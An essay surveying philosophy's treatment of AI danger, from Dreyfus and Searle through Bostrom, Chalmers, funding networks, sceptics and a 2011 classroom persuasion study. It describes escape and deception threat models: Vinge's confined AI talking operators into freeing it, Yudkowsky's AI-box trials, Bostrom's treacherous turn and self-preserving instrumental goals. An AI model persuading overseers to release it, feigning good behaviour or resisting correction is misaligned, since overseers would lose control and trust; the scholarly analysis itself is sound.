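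Dreyfus also had an argument for why progress would stop. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, while one that checked only a fixed list would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. Dreyfus thought people avoid both failures because they keep an indefinite number of facts on the fringes of consciousness without examining each one.

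Giving the program rules for deciding what is relevant doesn't help, because it will need more rules for deciding when those apply. Students were still learning this in 1998, when the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* used the same racetrack example, except that the jockey has the allergy. The presentation added that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had tried to write out the relevance rules and failed after inventing more than a thousand.

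In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus placed more weight on the body. A person at a racetrack has needs, habits and physical skills that make some things stand out as important before any reasoning starts. A skilled driver changes gear without consulting a rule, and Dreyfus doubted that a hidden rule was there to find. In his view, a machine with no body and nothing at stake would have to be told everything, which would be an endless task.

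Researchers at MIT thought Dreyfus was too confident about the limits of computers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that no digital computer was likely to move a mechanical arm quickly enough for a game of ping-pong. A reviewer of Dreyfus's 1972 book in The New York Review of Books complained that its examples were old and was not very interested in reading again about a chess program's defeat.

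The reply that has lasted best is that a machine can learn from examples, as Turing proposed, so nobody has to write the rules. Its teachers need not know how it picks out what matters. Dreyfus thought no kind of digital program would work for translating ordinary language, but digital systems that learn from huge collections of text now translate well. His criticism of programming by explicit rules has held up much better than his claims about the limits of digital computers.

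Dreyfus's argument has more to do with danger than Lucas's does, because it is about what machines can do. If no digital computer could cope with everyday situations, none could outwit people in politics or war, and the argument for danger would fail at its first step. But Dreyfus expected computers to do well at formal problems with clear rules, and Wiener's example of a computer trained on war games is close to such a problem. A machine that cannot tell what is relevant would also be dangerous in charge of missiles, even if it would be bad at plotting against people. Dreyfus did not discuss this danger, and in 1965 he was warning about wasted time and money.

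### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle granted for the sake of argument much of what Dreyfus had denied. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but he argued against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would answer no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could do the same.

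Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to pass others out. He doesn't know that the batches are a story and questions about it, or that the characters he passes out are the answers. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

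The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought this assumed what they needed to prove. His answer is not conclusive either, because it relies on the man being able to report everything his head contains, which the defenders dispute.

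Whoever wins that dispute, Searle's argument offers no reassurance about danger. It concerns what happens inside the room, but any damage depends on the answers that come out, and Searle stipulated that these are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose the messages are a bank's correspondence in Chinese, and the man passes out instructions to transfer money. If the rules produce messages that are persuasive enough to clerks, the bank can lose everything while the man understands none of it.

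Searle drew the opposite conclusion in a 2014 review of a book by Nick Bostrom. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes his claim that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us "is not a real danger", because they have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. Searle argued that fear of a malicious machine requires the malice to be real, and that malice can't be real without consciousness. But he agreed that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight, so his reassurance covers only machines that set out to do harm on their own.

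Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, replied with an example from chess. A chess program can tune itself through play, much as Wiener's checkers program did. It may come to place a high value on having both rooks on the c-file and then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. Perhaps it doesn't really desire this and has only what Häggström calls a "z-desire", which works like a desire but involves no experience, but it can still win the game. If a program can acquire an aim like that without instructions, a more capable program could acquire a worse one, and Searle's argument gives no reason to think otherwise.

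The version of MIT's Minds and Machines course last revised in October 2015 assigned excerpts from Searle. His paper is clear and hard to answer, so students have good reason to read it. But they could easily conclude, as Searle himself did, that if he is right, there is nothing to fear.

### Weizenbaum and the judge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, did write about harm. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone, and some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy.

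In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, whether or not computers can do them. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement and some experience of human life, as when a judge sentences a prisoner. He also described large computer systems that had grown over the years until nobody understood them. Organisations still relied on these systems, and officials could say that the computer had made the decision.

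Weizenbaum's fear differs from the one in the four-step argument because people hand over their responsibilities to his machines, which don't seize anything or resist correction and may work perfectly. In Cade's 1966 scenario, governments also hand over power, but the result is a superhuman machine in command, whereas Weizenbaum thought something had already gone wrong when an ordinary program sentenced one prisoner.

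Weizenbaum's argument is strong in that it doesn't depend on guesses about future technology, but weak in that it needs a reason to prefer human judgement even when a program would be fairer. A prisoner whose judge is tired or prejudiced might reasonably want the program. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, titled his review of Weizenbaum's book "An Unreasonable Book". The book became an early classic of computer ethics, so a student was more likely to read it in a course on the duties of programmers than in one on Turing and Searle.

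### Weak machines, the mind or science fiction?

One explanation for why philosophy courses didn't ask whether machines were dangerous is that the machines could do too little to frighten anyone. Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his report in 1973. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in computer models of the brain, but found the work on general-purpose robots deeply disappointing. Methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. In a televised debate that year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. British funding for AI research then fell sharply.

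The dates don't fit this explanation well, since Anderson chose his eight papers nine years before Lighthill's report. The report can at most help explain why nobody added a question about safety later. Philosophers were also willing to discuss machines that did not exist. Dreyfus complained in 1965 that Putnam, Scriven and Ziff, three of Anderson's contributors, assumed engineers would eventually build robots that behaved indistinguishably from humans. People who could imagine such a robot to ask whether it had feelings could also have asked whether it was safe. The weakness of real machines may still have mattered, because safety becomes urgent only when somebody might build the robot, while the question about feelings is interesting even if nobody ever does.

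Philosophers' interest in the mind explains more. Dreyfus described them as using "mechanical brains" to recast an older dispute between behaviourists, who explained the mind in terms of behaviour, and followers of Descartes, who thought of it as something inner and separate. A robot that behaves exactly like a person is an ideal test case, because asking whether it thinks is a way of asking whether there is more to thinking than behaviour. Whether the robot is dangerous makes no difference to that question. Lucas wanted to refute the view that people are machines, and Searle wanted to know what understanding consists in, so both used the computer mainly to learn about human beings.

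The remaining explanation is that danger sounded like science fiction. By 1968, when Stanley Kubrick's *2001* introduced the murderous computer HAL, a lecturer who raised the subject might have expected laughter. Wilks calls artificial superintelligence a staple of science fiction and argues that such stories helped motivate its revival in 2014. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from an institute that works on the dangers of AI, describes how the association can distort debate. People who know AI from films picture mad scientists with robot armies, while people who work on AI every day may dismiss anyone who worries about it as a naive technophobe.

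That may well have happened in philosophy departments too, but it is hard to check, because lecturers rarely write down why they left out a topic they find silly. Both accounts also come from much later, and MIRI had an interest in explaining why people dismissed its concerns. Philosophers were not generally embarrassed by strange stories, and they told them, as with the man in the Chinese room, when they wanted to learn something about the mind. Margaret Boden's 1990 anthology, *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, was still mainly about the mind. It included papers by Turing, Searle, the Dreyfus brothers and the designers of artificial neural networks.

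## How the argument for danger entered academic philosophy

Boden's 1990 anthology was still mainly about the mind. People who wanted to know whether an intelligent machine would be dangerous discussed the question in magazines, at engineering conferences and online. Some used the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes the list as a source of ideas that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed. Almost twenty more years passed before a leading philosopher of mind set out the argument for danger in a journal.

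### Vinge, Joy and Yudkowsky

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he called this event the Singularity because he thought that existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

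Good had already described the intelligence explosion, and Cade had argued that rivalry would push nations towards superhuman machines. Vinge's new argument was about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could safely use the results of such machines by keeping them behind physical barriers or binding them with rules. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A ten-minute coffee break for the masters would give the prisoner nineteen years to think. He could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set him free. In the same way, a confined machine could get free just by talking to its operators, without having to choose them as Good's machine of 1970 did.

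Vinge thought rules would not work either, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would then build unsafe ones. He expected this even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of the result. That is too strong as a general claim about technology, since taboos and laws have so far kept people from cloning human beings, although cloning offers much less military or commercial advantage.

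Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen, partly because John Searle might be right about machines. Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do, but Vinge imagined superhuman computers as "awake", so he still did not separate the old question of whether machines can think from the newer one of whether they are dangerous.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to many more readers in April 2000 with an essay in the magazine Wired. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil after a conference. He treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a single problem because products of all three might copy themselves. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and a large factory, but Joy feared that these newer technologies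 would let small groups do enormous damage with little more than knowledge. He proposed that people give up some lines of research altogether, a milder version of Butler's remedy.

Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in July that Joy's article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and at the Aspen Institute. Joy added little about why a machine would have bad goals, but he grouped AI with engineered germs as a danger. Because he was a successful technologist, critics could not dismiss him as ignorant of computers.

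Yudkowsky, who had no university post, worked on the question of goals. He began as an enthusiast. In a 1996 web essay he reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years, and that once machines did the research, each doubling would take half as long as the last because the machines would be working twice as fast. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observes that physics rules out infinite speed and that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

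In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with money from two technology entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence quickly, but he came to think that intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. The institute's book-length web document "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) treated benevolent goals as something engineers had to design. Good had asked for machines that aimed to serve people, and Yudkowsky tried to explain how to build them. He later hoped for a proof that a system would keep its benign values and pass them on to any system it created. Chalmers called this an ideal to aim for but thought it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first advanced AI.

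Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim about the prisoner. In 2002 he played a confined AI in typed conversations with people who were sure they would never let it out, and the first two let him out. He didn't publish the conversations, and two cases are too few to show how often this would work, but they weaken the claim that no sensible guard would ever give in.

### Bostrom's papers and book

Nick Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy and took part in the same online discussions. His paper "Existential Risks" (2002) defined a category that included both a badly programmed superintelligence and dangers such as nuclear war. In one of his examples, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing that person.

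The category mattered because it gave philosophers an argument for studying this kind of danger before anyone had experienced it. People usually make technology safer by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. Bostrom added that he thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, an opinion he did not derive from a calculation.

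The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's short 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine is neither malicious nor malfunctioning. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem, but the harm was limited to its owner's bankruptcy. Bostrom still thought that people would probably have to risk building superintelligence at some point, and that a friendly one could protect them from other dangers.

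In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom turned these examples into two general claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. His list of means that almost any agent would want included survival, unchanged goals, resources, greater intelligence and better technology. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for a similar list in 2008. Bostrom stated the two claims separately, so a critic could accept one and reject the other.

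*Superintelligence* (2014), published by Oxford University Press, added two ideas that philosophers still argue about. In one, Bostrom expressed a machine's rate of improvement as the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose the machine does the design work itself, and the effort doubles whenever its ability doubles. If the difficulty stays the same, each doubling takes as long as the last, and growth is exponential. If the difficulty doubles too, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The fraction clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen.

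The other idea was the "treacherous turn". A machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and to stop once they no longer can. If so, years of good conduct are little evidence that a machine's goals are good. Thomas Ryan had used a similar idea in a 1977 novel, in which a computer program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. A natural reply is that machines will be bad at deception before they are good at it, so people should catch some early attempts. That is reassuring if people stop when they catch one, but much less so if they only train the machine until they can no longer see the fault.

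### Chalmers numbers the premises

David Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he took up the subject, because of his work on consciousness. He wrote his article after an invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2009, and published it in the Journal of Consciousness Studies the next year. It uses three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument, slightly reworded, is short:

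1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon afterwards" within decades. He thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

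Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain seems to be a machine, and that people should eventually be able to copy any machine closely enough to get the same behaviour. He then answered objections that students had been reading for decades. He replied that Lucas and Dreyfus had at most shown that the brain is not an ordinary rule-following computer. The premise doesn't depend on such a computer, since engineers could build a system that works in whatever way the brain does. He set Searle's objection aside by defining intelligence entirely in terms of behaviour, because a machine's behaviour is what would transform the world.

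The second premise depends on how people create AI. Ordinary reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers noted that doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't produce a more intelligent brain either. Machine learning is different because researchers can usually improve the learning method or run it for longer, and Chalmers expected AI to come from a method that people can extend in this way.

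The third premise is Good's argument with its missing step supplied. Chalmers called that step the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admitted that this was the most promising point for opponents to attack, because the gains might shrink with each generation. In its favour, he argued that the difference between Turing and an average person is small on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of the kind. The example is weak because Turing relied on earlier mathematicians and on engineers. His computer therefore does not show what one clever person can design alone.

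Chalmers's "defeaters" are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. These include disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of resources, a lack of motivation in people or machines, and active prevention. He kept the list narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, his conclusion would be trivially true. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. But when he discussed this at the military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not block AI, since a foreign power might then build it first.

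None of this yet shows that AI++ would be dangerous. To address that question, Chalmers contrasted David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also bring a morality explosion. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. On that view, a machine that valued scientific progress and was neutral about people would be enough to cause disaster in the long run.

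He suggested developing early systems inside a simulated world, with as little information as possible passing in or out. But he agreed with Vinge that such a world could not contain a superintelligence, because a system is useful only if people can observe it, and if they can observe it, it can affect them. He also pointed out that if the simulated systems were conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide.

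### A published reply, and what the journal changed

In one of the 26 commentaries the journal gathered, the AI researcher Drew McDermott rejected the third premise. He argued that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, will approach a limit and never reach AI++. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument already excludes this, because he counts a new generation only if it improves on its creator by at least a fixed amount. Chalmers is right about the logic, but he concedes that McDermott can deny that improvements of that size will continue, and the definitions don't show that they will.

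Chalmers counted about four commentaries as wholeheartedly in favour of the idea that a singularity is likely, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as thoroughly sceptical. The commentators had agreed to write about the subject, so these numbers don't measure opinion among philosophers in general.

Only three of the commentaries were mainly about how to make a singularity go well, and none of the nine academic philosophers wrote any of those three. Several of the philosophers wrote about consciousness, or about whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. Prinz (2013), one of the nine, took the time frame to mean that AI++ would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive. The subject had entered a philosophy journal, but many of those who wrote about it still treated it as a puzzle about the mind rather than something to fear.

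The main change, then, was in the topic's standing. Chalmers said that the main themes were old and that he wanted to treat them more rigorously. A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity* compared his paper to the film *The Terminator*, because both had brought old ideas to a wider public. But the paper, unlike the film, set out an argument with premises, so a sceptic now had to say which premise was false. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard an early version as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines all three at the start, perhaps because of such criticism.

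Before 2010, a graduate student who wanted to write about machine takeover had a few scattered papers and a lot of websites to cite. Afterwards, the student could start from a numbered argument by a famous philosopher and the published objections to it. Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, lists a special issue of the journal and several volumes of essays among the results.

### Institutes, student groups and their donors

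Students who wanted to study the argument also needed supervisors and salaries. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, within a new school funded by the technology writer James Martin. The institute was part of the philosophy faculty and studied several large questions about humanity's future, including AI. Its largest later donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the institute, starting in 2020, the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money, then declined to renew its remaining contracts. It closed in April 2024.

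The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Tallinn provided the initial funding. He had told Price in a shared taxi in Copenhagen that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. That December, a philosophy blog post, *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), cited the Singularity Institute, the Oxford institute and the new Cambridge centre as evidence that many people now took the subject seriously, although some still derided it.

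Students were brought into the debate by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape around 2009 to 2011, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped to start organisations that encouraged people to give more and choose careers carefully. Student groups at many universities discussed its ideas every week. The groups focused mostly on poverty and charity at first, and later spent much more time on existential risk. Open Philanthropy eventually paid some of the organisers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation that Open Philanthropy also supports, paid philosophers to work on AI risk for several months.

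A student might hear the argument at a discussion group, study it at an institute and write about it on a fellowship, all funded by the same donor. In a 2021 paper called "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field of existential risk, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own hopes for a high-technology future into the definition of existential risk. They also argued that a field concerned with everybody's survival should include many more kinds of people. Cremer reported that some scholars were afraid to criticise leading figures because they might lose funding.

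Defenders can reply that a rich supporter doesn't make an argument worse. Wiener and Good had no such donors, and the Leverhulme Trust, an old British charity with no ties to effective altruism, gave £10 million for another centre on AI at Cambridge. Chalmers defended the attention more simply, writing that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

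This answers the charge that the subject isn't worth anyone's time. It doesn't quite answer Cremer and Kemp, who also wanted to study existential risk. They objected to which questions people ask and who gets to ask them, and money can affect both even when every argument is honest. Chalmers's case supports both sides. He had thought about the intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in an AI laboratory in Indiana, and believed then that the idea was his own. But he first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, and the institute's invitation led him to write about the subject.

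### Four ways to survive

Philosophers now often start from the danger and ask how people might escape it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025) reduces the argument for danger to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of the premises, and the paper describes four main ways a premise could be false.

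In the first, a *technical plateau*, the science turns out to be too hard. The difficulty is that AI has been improving quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough.

A *cultural plateau* is a lasting ban. It would need worldwide agreement in a race where every competitor gains by carrying on. Vinge made the same point, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat it as a difficulty rather than as proof that a ban is impossible. They think a frightening accident might bring a ban about. They therefore suggest that a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a small city could also prevent the shock that would have led to a ban before a later AI destroyed everyone. They don't conclude that people should allow such disasters, but they think safety researchers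 should plan how to use accidents as well as how to prevent them.

*Alignment* means that the machines have no goal that requires our destruction. They don't have to love us, and a machine that cared only about obscure mathematics might qualify. But it would still need energy and materials, and it might resent, or at least resist, being controlled. If it instead flew off into space and left us alone, the company that built it would have lost its product and would start building another that stayed.

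The last way is *oversight*, in which people reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long period. If the risk of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, independent of other years, humanity's chance of lasting three thousand years would be about 5%. The argument is less convincing if safety keeps improving and the yearly risk shrinks. The three philosophers answer that new abilities will sometimes get ahead of safety methods, and that a few bad periods may be enough for a fatal failure.

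Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have already failed. Their examples, turned into percentages, show how much the answer depends on the person:

| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
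| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is unreasonable, given the difficulties with each story. Their method makes it hard to be casually confident, but its inputs are guesses, and a fifth way to survive would lower every figure in the last column. The method also puts the burden of proof on the optimist, as its inventors intend. A sceptic may reject that burden, since people don't usually need a survival story for a danger nobody has shown to be real.

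### The sceptics

Sceptics have often made their case in newspapers and interviews instead of journals, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which tries to assess three of their popular arguments with philosophical rigour. A prominent example is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who has questioned how much attention worries about existential risk from AI deserve. Some of Chalmers's commentators had made a similar complaint. McDermott was more concerned about the environment, and Daniel Dennett about our dependence on the internet. This complaint does not refute the argument for danger, because a danger can be real even if another matters more, but it may be a fair objection to how people divide their money and attention.

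David Thorstad attacks the argument itself in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He argues that the idea of machines quickly improving themselves until they far surpass us rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has successfully defended those assumptions. He wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which had money from Open Philanthropy, so the donors evidently funded some critical work as well. It first appeared as a working paper, and Philosophical Studies included it in its 2025 volume.

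Computer chips show why someone might doubt that machines designing better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but economists have estimated that by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If intelligence is like this, a machine that is better at design also faces harder design problems, and Bostrom's ratio of design effort to difficulty may never get large. AI could supply the extra researchers, since people can copy a program much faster than they can train an engineer. Whether the copies would multiply faster than the problems get harder is an empirical question, which neither Good's reasoning nor Chalmers's numbered premises can settle.

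Thorstad's objection weakens Chalmers's argument more than it weakens Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's. Chalmers's argument requires each generation of AI to improve on the last by a fixed amount within decades. The newer argument allows a few thousand years for AI to become powerful, and slow growth might be enough.

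## What philosophy students are taught about the danger, and how they respond

Chalmers's critics could spend months on a single premise, but undergraduates usually have a week or two and rely on a teacher to choose the readings and tell them how far the experts disagree. Few teachers record how their students respond. Geoff Anders did in 2011, and he also surveyed his students to see whether their opinions had changed.

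### Three sessions in 2011

Anders wrote that his main aim in his two classes was to teach students to construct and assess arguments. In the three sessions on extinction, however, he set out to persuade them, using both rational and non-rational methods. Before those sessions, he told the students nothing about the subject, except that he said a couple of times that the AI arguments were "awesome" or "epic".

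Where he could, Anders chose material he thought people would find "freaky", such as a video of the walking robot BigDog. He didn't comment on how strange it looked, because he didn't want the students to think he was trying to unsettle them. Then he played two clips from the film *Terminator 2*. The first showed a future war between humans and robots, and gave the students a vivid image of catastrophe. In the second, characters discussed how people built Skynet, the film's hostile AI. He picked that clip because it had the most ominous dialogue he could find.

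He also asked the students to plan as an AGI would if its only goal were to become the best possible chess player. They began with obvious steps, such as studying the rules and calculating moves. Anders pointed out that people who carried out this plan would starve, and that the machine would turn off as soon as a thunderstorm cut its power. A backup generator would solve that, but humans might not want to install one. He told the students that they had solved the power problem only to replace it with "the human compliance problem". He kept asking how the AI would do whatever they suggested.

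The exercise teaches instrumental convergence without using the term. Students work out for themselves that electricity and obedient people would be useful to a machine whose only goal is chess. Some went on to imagine machines far more inventive and powerful than the one in the film.

But Anders had also given the machine only one goal. A human chess champion cares about things besides chess, and would not take over a power station to play better. The exercise is good evidence of what a planner with one unlimited goal would have reason to do, but we can't conclude much from it about whether engineers will build one.

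Anders reported a statistically significant shift in the students' answers, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. His summary gives the direction of the shift but not its size. Expecting a larger and worse impact from AGI is also a weaker result than he was aiming for. A student who stopped expecting AI to make life easier and started expecting it to put people out of work would have moved in the direction he wanted on both questions without expecting extinction.

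### From almost any goal to an actual machine

Anders set out the reasoning as an "AGI Apocalypse Argument" with fifteen steps. Its core, with the assumptions that the conclusion needs placed first, is this:

1. People will soon invent an AGI.
2. An AGI with almost any goal would pursue it in a way that has an overwhelming impact on the world.
3. For almost any goal, pursuing it in that way would be a catastrophe for humans.
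4. Therefore, an AGI with almost any goal would cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore, there will be an AGI catastrophe soon.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, illustrates the third step with an example. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they will compete for energy if each project might fail for lack of it. Someone who would be content with a red front door has no reason to compete, so the same reasoning applies to a machine devoted to chess only if it wants as much of its goal as it can get.

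In *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, the online discussion of the study, a commenter gave a shorter argument for the same step. Most possible states of the world contain no humans, so a machine that achieves its goal will, for most possible goals, leave no humans alive. Another commenter replied that a fraction of an infinite set means nothing until somebody says how to count it. He was right about the mathematics. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even when they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third do when two odd numbers are listed before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, although this list also includes every number.

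This fault could be repaired by counting goals by the length of the program needed to state them. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is harder to repair, because it goes from possible machines to the one that people will build. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 possible goals are deadly. If engineers picked a goal at random, the chance of disaster would be 99.9%. If they aimed for a safe goal and hit it nine times out of ten, the chance would be 10%, and it would still be 10% if only half of all possible goals were deadly. The chance of disaster therefore depends on how well engineers aim, and the argument has no premise about that.

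Commenters made the same point about books and computer programs, which nobody picks at random either. A defender of the argument replied that programs work only after people test and fix them, and that nobody could debug a "seed AI" (an early machine that improves itself) because it would try to take over the world the first time anyone ran it.

Others expected the first such machine to crash because its code would be full of mistakes. The defenders had a good answer, which was that the first version in which the intelligence works would then probably still have mistakes in its goals. Engineers notice a fault in a machine's planning because the machine fails at its tasks, but a fault in its goals may be harder to notice, particularly if the machine is waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn. But this answer assumes that engineers would not catch such faults while machines are still weak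 enough to stop.

One sceptic preferred to look at engineers' record with ships and bridges, where accidents like the Titanic and the Tacoma Narrows bridge account for only a small part of the risk. That record is a fair place to start, but engineers could build better bridges after Tacoma Narrows collapsed, and there might be no second try with AGI.

Later versions of the argument address the gap more directly. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's version with a premise called "Alignment Difficulty". It holds that systems with the right aims will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. This is a claim about engineering and business, so people can look for evidence of it, but they can't establish it by counting possible goals. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* judges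 a similar argument to be "suggestive but not watertight".

### The critics and the missing control group

Several people who read the study were unimpressed by its result. One could think of no threat that undergraduates wouldn't fear more after mandatory classes with a competent teacher who believed in it. Another said that since Anders taught at a Catholic college, he could probably have persuaded his students that AGI was the second coming of Christ. Someone accused the whole post of promoting "the dark arts". Critics also complained that he had not assigned students homework to look for counterarguments, and had neither invited nor quoted an expert who disagreed with him.

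Anders replied that he had been testing a method of persuasion, not trying to find out what students would make of an unbiased presentation. This is a reasonable defence of his aim, since someone testing whether an advertisement works doesn't have to show people the competitor's advertisement too.

Anders's reply about control groups was weaker. He thought the first survey was enough to show what students believe when nobody teaches them about AGI, but it shows only what they believed at the start. Their answers might have changed by the end even without the teaching, for example because they had seen a news story or taken the question more seriously the second time. They may also have guessed what he hoped to hear. He did his best to appear neutral, but spending three sessions on one danger suggested that he took it seriously.

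He was more interested in a suggestion to teach another class about a different threat, such as an alien invasion. If those students came to fear aliens just as much, the fear would be due to the teacher rather than the argument about AGI. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a later experiment that assigned essays to readers by birth date.

One reader noticed that a table listed the second survey answers of three students in the 8.30 a.m. class as their change between surveys. Anders should have left those entries blank because the students had no answer from the first survey. A student who answered 8 would appear to have risen by 8, which can badly distort an average. Anders corrected the table, accidentally restored the error in a later version, and corrected it again. His conclusions did not change because his final comparison included only students who had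 completed both surveys.

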